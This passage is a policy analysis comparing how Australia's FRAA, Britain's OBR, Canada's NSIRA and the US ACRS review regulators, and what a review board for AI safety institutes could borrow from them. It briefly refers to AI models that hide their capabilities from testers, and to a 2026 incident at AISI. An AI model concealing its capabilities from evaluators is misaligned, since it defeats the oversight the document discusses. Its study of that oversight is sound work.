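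The authority concluded that supervision was generally effective and that resolution was much less developed. *'Helpful guidance and reinforcement' of APRA's existing priorities* (Hilder and Doherty, 2023) notes that this matched APRA's own assessment. An agency will readily accept conclusions it had already reached, and a public report can help it get funding to act on them. But the agreement also raises the question of whether the authority found anything APRA did not already know.

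It found at least one such problem, which concerned assets that are not traded on a stock exchange, such as airports, toll roads and office buildings. Funds have to estimate what these assets are worth, and a wrong estimate can treat some members unfairly. *APRA falls short on unlisted assets oversight* (Nath, 2023) quotes the authority's finding that APRA had acted "in response to ongoing media coverage", not because it had spotted the problem itself. This is the kind of finding about effectiveness that Hayne wanted, because it shows that the regulator was slow to notice a risk.

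APRA (2023) supported the recommendations and promised to act on them, partly through work already under way. According to the government's statement, *Effectiveness and capability review of APRA* (Australian Treasury, 2023), the recommendations covered understanding risks in superannuation, improving staffing and technology, communicating more openly and quickly, and preparing for fund failures.

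The Australian Treasury's *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority* (2025), a briefing that the government later released, shows that officials gave the financial services minister, Stephen Jones, the authority's preliminary recommendations and asked for a reply by 7 June 2023. They also asked him to agree to work towards tabling the report on 13 July, when Parliament would not be sitting. The form let him mark the recommendations "noted" or "please discuss". There is no evidence that Jones tried to change anything, and ministers reasonably want time to prepare a response. However, the act protects the authority's reports only from direction, so a minister can still see the recommendations and discuss them before the report is final.

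### The resignations and the longer cycle

The government had announced in its May 2023 budget that the authority would review each agency every five years instead of every two. *Industry questions reduced ASIC oversight* (Ford, 2023) reports the change alongside A$162.4 million for the government's priorities in the Treasury portfolio. On 13 July, the day Jones tabled the APRA review, the government said that Moore, Drummond and Fiona Crosbie, who had replaced Cass-Gottlieb, had resigned because of the longer cycle. The next review of ASIC would begin in 2026 and that of APRA in 2027.

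The law had not yet changed and still required another review of each agency by 30 June 2025, but the authority had no members to conduct one. The government put the change into two bills before it passed in a third, which became law on 4 December 2025. The government therefore ran the authority for more than two years on a timetable that Parliament had not approved. The members' protection from removal did not prevent this, because nobody had to dismiss them.

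The government argued mainly that the agencies needed time to carry out one set of recommendations before the next review, but also that less frequent reviews could be more thorough. In its reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) added that the new cycle better balanced the benefits of oversight against the cost of reviews. Labor and Greens senators on the committee had accepted the case for fewer, more thorough reviews, according to Financial Newswire's *Govt, Green Senators back less oversight of ASIC, APRA* (2025).

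The argument about time is fair, since ASIC could hardly replace its technology and show results within two years. But the authority had planned to look at different activities in each review, so it could have examined enforcement while ASIC replaced its technology.

The claim that a longer interval would make reviews more thorough is weaker. The Parliamentary Library's digest, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Financial Systems and Other Measures) Bill 2025* (2025), reports that two opposition senators, Andrew Bragg and Dean Smith, pointed out that the authority would have no panel until shortly before the next review. A longer interval would not produce a deeper study if nobody was working during it. The digest also reports that the Governance Institute of Australia would have accepted three years at most, and that the law academic Andy Schmulow warned that gaps in enforcement could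 go unnoticed for five years.

Some of the critics represented the firms that ASIC and APRA regulate. The Financial Services Council called the change a "watering down" of Hayne's recommendations. AFMA, which represents more than 130 banks, brokers and other financial market participants, rejected the government's reasoning. These firms may want better regulation, but they also benefit from a board that listens to their complaints about regulators. AI developers might support a review board for the same reasons.

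The opposition's strongest example was the collapse of two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian. In the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), Jane Hume and Matthew Canavan wrote that more than 12,000 Australians had lost over A$1 billion in retirement savings. They argued that this was the wrong time to reduce scrutiny.

Nobody can show that another review would have prevented those losses. But the 2022 review had found that ASIC needed better technology and data, particularly in its Financial Services and Wealth Group, and the follow-up planned for 2023–24 would have checked whether ASIC had improved them.

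The 2025 amendment also allows the authority to have no members between reviews. According to the authority's website, the next two assessments are due by 30 June 2028, and as of August 2026 a new panel was still to be appointed. If the authority takes until the deadline, its first two reports on ASIC will be nearly six years apart.

### Britain's external reviews of its budget forecaster

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic and budget forecasts, has periodic reviews rather than a standing reviewer. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the OBR's non-executive members, who oversee the office but do not run it, to appoint an outside person or body to review its reports at least once every five years.

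Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, carried out the first review in 2014. The OECD completed the second in 2020, and Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, led the most recent one. All brought experience from similar institutions abroad, which is useful when a country has only one forecaster of its kind. Foreign reviewers are also less likely to want a job from the body they are reviewing.

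The OBR's non-executives can start a review without waiting for a minister. In Australia, the duty to conduct a review falls on an authority that may have no members, and only a minister can appoint them. A weakness of the British method is that the OBR chooses its own reviewer and could pick a friendly one. The reviewer also has no role after reporting in checking whether the OBR follows the advice.

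The biggest recent change at the OBR came from a separate investigation. On 26 November 2025, its forecast became available online before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had delivered the budget. The non-executives investigated with help from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Within a week they reported that weaknesses in the OBR's website had caused the early release, and that somebody had also opened the previous forecast early. They recommended publishing forecasts more securely, and the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. A five-yearly review of the quality of the OBR's reports would probably not have found these weaknesses.

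### What a standing board gains and costs

A standing board can follow up on its own recommendations. In 2022 the authority knew which ASIC projects it wanted to check, and its members knew what ASIC had promised. A new panel in 2027 or 2028 will have the files and perhaps some of the same Treasury staff, but its members will have to learn what the earlier members knew. They may also be less willing to press for changes that others proposed.

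The authority argued that, as a permanent body, it could develop consistent measures over several years, which a one-off review could not do. A reviewer who assesses an agency every five years can compare its performance at two points, but may not know whether it improved steadily or only in the months before the review.

A standing board can also react to events if the law lets it choose its subjects. The Australian authority could open an extra inquiry only at the minister's request, so even with members in office, it could not have decided by itself to open one into Shield and First Guardian. A report on either scheme alone might also have broken the single-case rule.

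A board's members and staff must also be paid every year, and the agency has to find documents, attend interviews and comment on drafts. If reviews come too often, managers may spend more time describing improvements than making them. Members who meet the same executives for years may grow sympathetic towards them. Appointing a new panel for each review avoids this risk. Good candidates are scarce, as Hayne noted when he considered outside members for ASIC's own board.

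The length of the cycle matters more for an AI safety institute than for a financial regulator. If AISI were reviewed every five years, its first review might not have reported until late 2028. A standing board could have examined the effects of AISI's new name, priorities and department while the people responsible were still in their jobs. In some years the board could just check on its old recommendations, which would take much less of the institute's time than a full review.

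### The duplication objection

Critics of a new board can reasonably ask why auditors and parliamentary committees should not do its work instead. The Australian authority began its 2022 review by describing the many ways others already held ASIC to account, and promised to "complement and not duplicate" them. The act lets the authority take other reviews into account, so it doesn't have to gather the same evidence again.

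Regulators do face many reviews. In July 2025 APRA (2025) wrote to the treasurer and the finance minister about its efforts to reduce the burden on industry. Its examples of independent scrutiny included the authority's 2023 review, an assessment that year of the rules for small and medium-sized banks, and a forthcoming review by the International Monetary Fund. The assessment of bank rules was about the regulatory framework, so it would not necessarily show whether APRA's supervisors noticed problems early. An agency can also use a review in its own defence, as APRA did when it cited the scrutiny as a way of keeping its rules balanced.

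The best evidence for the objection is a Senate committee's long inquiry into how ASIC investigates misconduct and enforces the law, a subject the authority had postponed reviewing. The committee completed its inquiry while the authority had no members. In July 2024, the committee reported that ASIC was failing and recommended splitting it up. This shows that elected politicians can review a technical agency thoroughly and go further than a cautious expert panel would.

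That inquiry also showed that a committee may not get all the material it wants. ASIC withheld some from the senators, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest. The authority could have demanded ASIC's files under its act and read them in confidence. Committees also choose their subjects partly for political reasons, and may turn to others after an election.

The objection is stronger for national auditors, which already have the necessary legal powers. If an auditor agreed to have a permanent technical team examine an AI safety institute every two years, a separate board would add little. But neither Britain nor Australia requires its auditor to review its AI institute's performance on a regular schedule.

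AISI has faced fewer outside reviews than ASIC, so a board would repeat less existing work. But AISI is also much smaller, and the experts who would have to answer the board's questions also test the models.

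## Canada's review agency for secret intelligence work

Anyone reviewing an AI safety institute would need to see its classified material, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the company secrets it holds, such as unreleased models and details of companies' internal security. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has had a legal right to read secret government files since 2019. It reviews the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. It can also review the national security work of any other federal department.

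NSIRA has a legal right to see almost every government file, but departments have sometimes been slow to hand files over. The public has often waited years for NSIRA's findings.

### What the 2019 act provides

Under the *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (Government of Canada, 2019), NSIRA has a chair and three to six other members. The cabinet appoints them on the prime minister's recommendation. The prime minister must first consult party leaders in both houses of Parliament, including the opposition, but doesn't have to follow their advice. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed once. They hold office "during good behaviour", which means a prime minister can't dismiss them over an unwelcome report.

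The cabinet can dismiss NSIRA's executive director, who hires and manages its staff, at any time. A government that can't dismiss the members at will could therefore still put pressure on the director. The act doesn't require members to have technical knowledge. The chair, Marie Deschamps, is a former Supreme Court judge. NSIRA may hire outside specialists, but the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that controls spending, must approve their pay. This requirement could seriously hinder an AI review board that competes with AI developers for specialists.

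NSIRA is entitled to timely access to any information that a department possesses or controls, including confidential legal advice, regardless of other laws. Officials must provide explanations as well as documents, and NSIRA decides what is relevant to its review. If departments decided, they could withhold an embarrassing email by calling it irrelevant.

The one exception covers cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' private discussions and the papers prepared for them. A similar exception would matter more in Britain than in most countries, because AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and the prime minister chairs a Cabinet committee on AI. A reviewer could read a test result but might not learn what ministers had said about publishing it.

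The act sets no penalty for a department that refuses or delays. NSIRA can summon witnesses and question them under oath when it investigates a complaint from the public, but not in an ordinary review.

NSIRA's members choose most of the subjects it reviews. Ministers can refer a matter to NSIRA but, unlike their Australian counterparts, cannot stop it from reviewing one. The act also requires some reviews. For example, NSIRA must examine how departments carry out the significant parts of every new or changed ministerial direction on national security. If AISI's reviewer had a similar duty, it would have had to look into Peter Kyle's 2025 instruction on testing models, even if nobody had complained.

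NSIRA writes several kinds of report, and the act requires the government to make only some of them public.

| Report | Who receives it | Must the government table it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports on CSIS and on CSE | The responsible minister | No |
| Report on an individual review | The responsible minister | No |
| Report on activity that may have broken the law | The responsible minister, who must send it to the attorney general | No |
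| Yearly report on NSIRA's own work and findings | The prime minister | Yes, within 15 sitting days |
| Special report in the public interest | The responsible minister | Yes, within 15 sitting days |

The power to issue a special report is the strongest of these, because NSIRA alone decides when one is in the public interest. It first used this power for a review of how agencies had shared intelligence about Chinese interference in Canadian politics.

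Before NSIRA publishes anything, it must consult the departments concerned to keep out legally privileged material and information that would harm national security, defence or international relations. Its recommendations are not binding, and the act doesn't require departments to respond to them. According to its website, departments do respond, and NSIRA publishes their responses.

### Access disputes with CSE

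Much of CSE's work takes place inside its computer systems, so a reviewer who sees only the documents CSE selects cannot easily tell what is missing. In its 2020 annual report, NSIRA adopted an approach it called "trust but verify", meaning it would check for itself what agencies told it. The pandemic then delayed this. In one review covering twelve departments, NSIRA could only analyse documents and meet officials while it worked on a better way to verify information independently.

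The pandemic did not fully explain NSIRA's trouble getting information from CSE. In a review of CSE's cyber operations against foreign targets, NSIRA reported that this trouble had harmed its work and that it could not be confident CSE had supplied everything.

By 2024 some departments were answering NSIRA faster and more completely, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025). But inconsistent disclosure was still "routine", some institutions resisted NSIRA's right of access, and old computer systems were an obstacle. NSIRA raised these problems with senior officials and sometimes with ministers, with "mixed results". The report doesn't discuss CSE separately, so it doesn't show whether CSE had become more cooperative than other agencies. In *6 years on, Canada's intelligence watchdog says it still struggles*, Malone (2025) took the complaints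 as evidence that the legal right of access had not solved the problem.

NSIRA puts pressure on departments with little effort by rating, in its published reviews, how well each one responded to it. The ratings take account of delays and of whether the answers were complete and accurate. In the review of how departments shared security information in 2023, all of them met NSIRA's expectations for responsiveness. A year later CSE met them again, but the immigration department met them only partially because of long delays.

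CSE's good ratings are weak evidence that the earlier dispute is over, because those two reviews relied mainly on records that departments must by law send to NSIRA each January. Reviewing those records is much less intrusive than looking inside CSE's operational systems.

A better test began in January 2026 with NSIRA's *Review of the Communications Security Establishment's Targeting Activities* (2026). In the letter announcing it, Deschamps told the defence minister that reviewers might ask for access to systems and independently inspect some of them. If CSE agrees, NSIRA will be able to search for evidence that nobody at CSE thought to offer. NSIRA also depends on CSE to run the top-secret computer network it uses.

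A right of access is also of little use when officials don't keep proper records. CityNews' *Spy watchdog urges stronger measures to avoid Canadian complicity in torture abroad* (2026) describes a review of whether departments had shared information that could lead to mistreatment in foreign custody. Canada's foreign ministry kept such poor records that NSIRA could not determine whether the ministry had complied with the law. An AI safety institute could unintentionally create the same problem by deleting transcripts or not recording why it chose a particular cap on computing power.

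Reviewers may also rely on the agency they review to tell them when something has happened. CSIS employees are allowed to commit certain offences while gathering intelligence, under rules that require CSIS to notify NSIRA. Bronskill (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority* that NSIRA never received some of these notifications.

### One review, from the choice of subject to the government's answer

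NSIRA's members look for activities to review that are new, important or especially likely to break the law. They chose, for example, the Canada Revenue Agency's audits of charities suspected of links to terrorism. A campaign group, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, had already reported that a division of the tax agency was carrying out these audits with little accountability, amid concern that it was singling out Muslim charities.

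In a typical review, NSIRA's staff spend several months reading documents, interviewing employees and asking for more material as new questions come up. Castanet's *Spy watchdog flags risk of bias in Canada Revenue Agency audits* reports that in this review they found the division had completed 37 audits between 2009 and 2022. NSIRA believed that 67 percent were aimed at Islamic organisations and 19 percent at Sikh ones. In about half the files, nobody had documented approval for choosing the charity. In five of the eight most recent audits, the final findings contained no concerns about terrorism.

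NSIRA did not conclude that the audits were discriminatory, because the tax agency had not collected the data needed to prove or disprove discrimination. NSIRA recommended that the agency audit only charities that posed a credible risk, and that it start collecting demographic data.

NSIRA sends its finished reviews to the responsible minister as classified documents. The Canadian Press, a news agency, obtained this review under the Access to Information Act, which lets the government remove protected passages before releasing a document. NSIRA then posted the review on its website. The tax agency said it accepted most of the recommendations and had begun documenting the reasons for its audits. It refused to collect the demographic data, citing privacy law.

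The review therefore improved the tax agency's record-keeping but left the main question open, and NSIRA could not force the agency to gather the evidence that might answer it. A board reviewing an AI safety institute could have the same problem if the institute tested each company's models differently. The board might suspect that the institute had been gentler with one company's models but be unable to show it.

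### Secret reports and late public versions

NSIRA completed nine reviews in 2024 and had published five when its annual report came out in December 2025. Both reviews that dealt only with CSE were still unpublished. One concerned CSE's "equities management framework", its process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw so that somebody can fix it or keep it secret for use in spying. The public knows that NSIRA made ten findings and seven recommendations about the framework, but not what they were.

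The torture review, which covers 2023, became public in July 2026, although NSIRA appears to have sent it to ministers in 2024. The review of offences by CSIS employees covers 2022 and 2023 and came out in September 2026. Some of this delay is necessary, since a careless sentence could expose a source. But NSIRA complains that departments ask for excessive or unsupported redactions "in every file" when somebody requests a report under the access law.

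Delays like these would do more damage in AI. If a board found that an institute had missed a dangerous capability, and the finding became public two years later, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. But the institute might still be using the same testing method, so even an old finding would have some value.

Global News' *Canada's spy agency didn't report potentially unlawful activity to feds* describes a top-secret NSIRA report that later became public. In 2023–24 CSIS admitted 22 instances of non-compliance with Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but did not formally report any of them to the minister. For years CSIS had thought it needed to report only offences that a court could try. In 2025, before the NSIRA report became public, CSIS's director approved a broader rule. NSIRA's scrutiny may have prompted the change, but the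 published account doesn't establish that. When journalists asked how many cases CSIS had reported since then, the minister's office would not say.

The secret version of an NSIRA report can give a minister the detail needed to fix a problem, and the public version lets others check whether the minister fixed it. Canada's act doesn't require NSIRA to produce both versions at the same time, and it sets no deadline for publishing an ordinary review. A board for an AI safety institute could avoid much of the delay in publication by writing a short unclassified version alongside the full report.

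### Reviews of AI in the intelligence agencies

In December 2025, NSIRA listed its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as in progress. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) describes the kind of project the reviewers may see. CSIS planned a pilot project early in 2026 to try AI tools for transcribing audio, translating material and examining documents.

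New Zealand has already finished a similar review. Its inspector-general of intelligence and security, Brendan Horsley, first published a research report on AI rules and how spy agencies might use the technology. He then published *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), an unclassified summary of his review of how the country's two agencies were using AI or planned to use it. His office usually deals with surveillance law, so it made sense to study AI before judging the agencies.

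These reviews cover how agencies use AI. A reviewer might ask whether CSIS's translation tool was accurate enough to support a decision about a suspect. Someone reviewing an AI safety institute would have to judge whether its tests could detect a model that was hiding its capabilities, which takes much more specialised knowledge.

NSIRA might already be able to review some of the work of Canada's AI safety institute. The institute is part of the federal industry department, and NSIRA can review any department's activities that relate to national security. That probably includes testing whether an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, but not testing for bias.

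### What an AI institute's reviewer could borrow

The most useful part of the Canadian law for an AI board is its broad right of access. NSIRA can follow an investigation from one agency to another, which its predecessors could not do. In its first review of how CSE and CSIS work together, it found two instances of non-compliance with the law in joint operations and a third in information sharing. AI institutes also work with intelligence agencies, so a reviewer with access only to the institute could miss a mistake that began at an intelligence agency.

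NSIRA's sampling methods would also work well for an AI safety institute's review board. In 2024 the immigration department made 770 disclosures of information to CSIS, and NSIRA checked a random sample of 250 disclosures between the department and CSIS. A board could sample an institute's transcripts in the same way, since there are far too many to read. Random sampling would also stop the institute from choosing which tests the board saw.

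NSIRA's purpose would transfer less well to an AI safety institute. NSIRA mostly reviews whether activities were lawful, reasonable and necessary. It may make any finding it thinks appropriate, but it leaves effectiveness mainly to a separate committee of parliamentarians. An institute uses few coercive powers, so it has fewer chances than a spy agency to break the law. The bigger risk is that its tests are poor even when they are lawful.

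NSIRA reported that Parliament gave its secretariat C$18.4 million for 2024–25. That is more than Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, so a full-size copy of NSIRA would cost more than the institute it reviewed. But NSIRA covers the whole federal government, and a board reviewing one small institute would need far fewer people.

The Canadian access right also covers only what departments possess or control. An institute's transcripts, emails and draft reports would clearly count, but a model that its testers access remotely on the developer's servers might not. In that case, the board could read the testers' records but could not repeat their tests without the developer's agreement.

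### Why companies might cooperate less

Intelligence agencies produce many of their own secrets and cannot refuse to deal with their government, whereas the developers that supply an AI safety institute with models can usually withdraw, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

A developer has understandable reasons to fear a review board. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a leaked method for defeating a model's safeguards could help attackers immediately. The experts best able to serve on the board may have worked for a competitor, or may do so later. A report might identify the developer even without naming it, and the developer's lawyers might worry that a critical finding would be used in a lawsuit.

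Canada's act requires NSIRA to keep security secrets and legal advice out of its public reports, but doesn't mention trade secrets. The Access to Information Act does protect them, but it governs requests for documents, not the reports NSIRA submits for tabling. A law for an AI board would need to protect trade secrets expressly, without giving companies the veto over publication that some of the American bills might create.

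Businesses face a similar choice over cyberattacks. In the United States, a 2015 law encourages them to share information about threats voluntarily, and a later law will require many of them to report incidents. In Wiley Connect's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, a law firm warns that the compulsory reports could add substantially to companies' burdens, partly because the reports must describe the affected systems. This is only indirect evidence about review boards, because the firm was writing about what companies must tell the government rather than who may check the government's work afterwards.

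The closest parallel in intelligence is the material that agencies get from foreign allies, who share it voluntarily, usually attach conditions, and could stop. CSIS, for example, tells foreign agencies not to pass on its information without permission. Even so, the Canadian act makes no exception for allies' secrets, so NSIRA can read them in government files. Canada remains in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Review bodies from all five countries meet to compare methods.

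This suggests that voluntary partners can tolerate a reviewer who keeps secrets well. But the allies need Canada's intelligence in return, and they are used to review because they have reviewers of their own. A developer gets less from an institute, mainly free expert testing and some government goodwill, and might give that up more easily.

Some developers might welcome a board. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain their models' behaviour in public after the 2026 incident at AISI. They have an interest in someone independent checking that AISI's controls now work, and that AISI protects the unreleased models and security details they share with it.

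Strict confidentiality rules could reassure a developer that mainly fears leaks, but a developer that fears the board will push the institute to run harder tests might still share less.

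## The committee of experts that reviews American nuclear regulation

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a group of part-time experts who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The committee examines whether the NRC has judged the engineering correctly, and it publishes its conclusions even when it disagrees with the NRC's staff. This is closer to reviewing AI tests than what Canada's review agency does, which is mostly to examine whether officials acted lawfully.

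Congress made the committee permanent in 1957, but the law requires only part of the work it later took on. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's work to the legal minimum. The NRC now plans to end some of the committee's functions, including its regular review of the agency's research.

### From an advisory group to a statutory committee

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It set up a group of outside experts on reactor hazards in June 1947 and a second group, on reactor sites, in 1950. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, it merged them in 1953.

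In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had doubts about the reactor's safety. The commission also tried to keep the committee's report from the public. The next year Congress established the committee by law and required its reports to be public. When Congress abolished the commission in 1974, it transferred the committee intact to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

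The statute *42 USC 2039* allows the committee up to 15 members, whom the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoint to four-year terms. The committee reviews the safety studies and licence applications that the commissioners refer to it, advises them on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards, and does any other work they request. Members choose their own chair. The statute sets no minimum size and does not protect members from removal.

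Five commissioners head the NRC and oversee a large technical staff. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* says that the committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners. The engineers whose work it criticises therefore have no say in who sits on it, but the commissioners do. This makes the committee better placed to report the staff's mistakes to the commissioners than to report the commissioners' own mistakes to the public.

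### Members, conflicts and staff

In its *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* (2026), the ACRS asked the commissioners for permission to recruit and proposed advertising through nuclear professional societies and technical organisations. The NRC advertised one vacancy in the Federal Register in May 2026. Members work about 100 days a year and need a security clearance, and their finances must comply with federal ethics rules.

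Members also check for conflicts of interest before each meeting. According to the ACRS transcript of a March 2025 subcommittee meeting, ten members and two consultants attended, and the chair recorded that there was a quorum and that nobody had a conflict. The designated federal officer came from the committee's own staff, whereas the one for NIST's visiting committee works in a NIST program office.

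The committee has full-time engineers who read documents first and consultants for subjects its members know less well. The U.S. Code's *Fellowship program of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; selection of fellowships* also requires it to run two-year fellowships for engineers and scientists, whom it selects by its own criteria. An AI board could use similar fellowships to bring in people who had recently run model evaluations, without making them members.

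### How a review becomes a public letter

When a company asks the NRC to approve a design or a method, the staff write a safety evaluation explaining whether they accept it. One committee member with the relevant expertise reads the documents and recommends whether the committee should review them. If the committee decides to do so, a subcommittee questions the company and the staff, usually in public. The full committee then meets, debates its position and writes a letter by consensus to the NRC's chairman or senior staff official.

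Members try not to repeat the staff's work. In the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), a transcript of a meeting with the commissioners, they explain that the staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules. The committee examines the "safety case", the overall argument that a reactor can control the heat it generates, remove that heat and contain radioactive material. It then looks closely at anything new, such as an unfamiliar coolant or valve.

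An AI board could divide the work in the same way. It could examine whether an institute's tests together support the institute's conclusion, without needing to rerun each test, and concentrate on new methods, such as techniques for detecting a model that hides its abilities.

Companies can make this difficult by claiming that too much of their material is a trade secret. The committee's vice chairman, Dave Petti, said one letter was among the hardest it had written because the company had marked everything proprietary. Members could read the material on a screen but could not discuss it in an open meeting. A board that reviewed tests of unreleased AI models would routinely face this problem.

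The NRC publishes the committee's letters on its website, along with the date of any reply. NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* (2025) lists 11 letters up to mid-November, but gives reply dates for only two. Some letters need little reply. In one, the committee praised an application from the reactor company NuScale as complete and well tested, and recommended that the NRC issue the staff's evaluation. But readers of the list cannot tell whether a letter without a reply date needed no answer or had not received one. A law for an AI board could avoid this by requiring a published answer to every recommendation, even if only a sentence accepting it.

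### A disagreement over a molten salt reactor

Terrestrial Energy is developing a reactor that runs on fuel dissolved in molten salt. It asked the NRC to accept its principal design criteria, the basic safety requirements that the finished design must meet. The chain reaction slows as the salt gets hotter, and the company wanted to rely on this effect to bring the reactor to a "safe state" after an accident. The reaction might still be going in that state, whereas regulators have traditionally required that operators be able to stop it.

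The NRC's staff drafted an evaluation accepting the criteria. A subcommittee discussed it on 20 March 2025, and the full committee considered it on 2 and 3 April. The committee set out its objections in a letter dated 21 April, ACRS's *Terrestrial Energy's Principal Design Criteria for the Integral Molten Salt Reactor* (2025).

The committee accepted that heat would slow the reaction, but wrote that nobody had shown this was enough to keep a reactor of this design safe. Most of the operating experience came from one experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1960s, which used a different fuel salt and produced 7.4 megawatts of heat, while Terrestrial's reactor would produce 442. For other types of reactor, engineers had demonstrated this kind of effect in test reactors and prototypes before relying on it in large plants. Until there was more experience, the committee wanted an automatic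 protection system and a shutdown system that could reliably stop the chain reaction.

The committee also thought it was premature for the company to drop a requirement for equipment to clean the air inside the containment building, because the design was unfinished. It also criticized the company for keeping its criteria secret, because the public needed them to understand why the reactor would be safe.

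The staff replied on 10 June, in NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Response to the Advisory Committee* (2025). They addressed each objection and concluded that their evaluation, "as written", already dealt with them. They said operators would be able to shut the reactor down by hand. When the company applied for a licence, it would have to prove that it could rely on the temperature effect, and existing rules required evidence such as analysis, testing or a prototype. The staff would also review the containment at that stage. They agreed that companies do not usually keep design criteria secret, but said the rules allowed it in this kind of early report.

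The NRC issued its evaluation of the criteria in September 2025, according to Terrestrial Energy. Petti appears to have been describing the same case when he told the commissioners in June 2026 that the staff had not agreed with the committee. He accepted that they could still say no later, but thought it better to settle the question early. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that it might sometimes be appropriate to fit the criteria to an innovative design.

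Nobody can yet say who was right, because the tests that would settle it have not been run. The staff had a reasonable case for waiting, since the company cannot operate a reactor without a licence. But a company that has spent years designing a plant around accepted criteria will be reluctant to change them. The committee did not get its way, but its letter gives whoever reviews the licence application a list of what the company still has to prove.

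An AI institute would usually be less able to postpone such a question. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to release a model, so a question that testers postponed could still be unresolved when millions of people started using the model.

### The review of the agency's research

Until recently, the committee also assessed the NRC's safety research programme every three years. These assessments are the closest match to reviewing an AI institute's science, because they covered a whole body of research and no company was waiting for a decision. An AI board could similarly examine whether the institute studies the right dangers, keeps its methods up to date with new models, and uses its researchers' findings in its testing.

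The committee sent its latest research review to the NRC on 12 March 2025 and got a reply about seven weeks later, on 1 May. An agency can more easily take that long to reply to a research review than to a review of a licence application, when a company is pressing for an answer.

Congress amended the law in 1977 to require the committee to study reactor safety research and report to Congress every year, then removed that duty in 1998, according to the history in the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* (2010). The reviews continued at the commissioners' request, so the NRC can end them by changing its own rules, without a vote in Congress. If legislators want regular reviews of an AI institute's research, they should put the duty and its timetable in the act.

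### The 2025 order and the committee's response

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025 as part of an effort to speed up nuclear licensing. The order directs the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum its statutory duties require, and says the committee's licensing reviews must focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

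Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who often criticises the NRC, thought this was the wrong time to shrink the committee. He told Government Executive (2025) that it had added members and expertise to deal with new kinds of reactor, and would now have to lose some of them.

Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, told the commissioners in June 2026 that members had already been trying to work faster and that the order had added urgency. Members now use a checklist to screen out documents that the law does not require them to review or that contain nothing new. They have replaced nine or ten subcommittees with three. They also settle some questions with the staff in a one-hour call instead of a subcommittee meeting, which saves time but leaves less of a public record.

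The commissioners have continued to send the committee difficult problems. They asked it to look at the Seabrook nuclear plant, where a chemical reaction is damaging the concrete. Members visited the site, held a public meeting and concluded that the company and the NRC had the problem under control. An ACRS list of its current work includes the restart of the Palisades plant, which the commissioners also asked it to review.

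The committee has continued to criticise the staff. ACRS's July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), broadly supported the NRC's plan to rewrite much of its reactor licensing system but warned that the speed and breadth of the changes could leave gaps and contradictions. For example, draft guidance on worst-case accidents did not make clear whether companies had to consider a surge in the nuclear reaction with no emergency shutdown. In some very small reactors, such a surge could be much worse than a loss of cooling. Members had prepared for the letter in closed sessions with the staff over six months.

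In September a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to explain how it was carrying out 27 rule changes under the order, including what part the expert committee had played.

### The November 2026 rule

The NRC published a rule on 17 November 2026 to carry out the order. The agency's February list, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), had called the rule the "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", but by November the agency was describing it as a way to focus the committee's expertise. Halnon said the rule reflected the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

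The table shows the main changes, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

| Subject | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | A review every three years | No regular review |
| Licence renewals | The commissioners must refer applications to the committee | They no longer have to |
| New regulations | The committee can propose one and get an answer within 90 days | No such right |
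| Minimum membership | None | Seven |

The rule also excludes physical security and off-site emergency planning from the committee's reviews. The commissioners could still request a particular study, including one of the research programme. But an agency is unlikely to request a review that it expects to be embarrassing, so a duty to review regularly is more valuable than reviews on request.

The loss of the 90-day answer also matters, because the committee could trigger that duty to respond on its own initiative. The statute sets no minimum number of members, so the minimum of seven is a small gain, but it helps only if the commissioners fill vacancies. The committee has had nine members over the past year.

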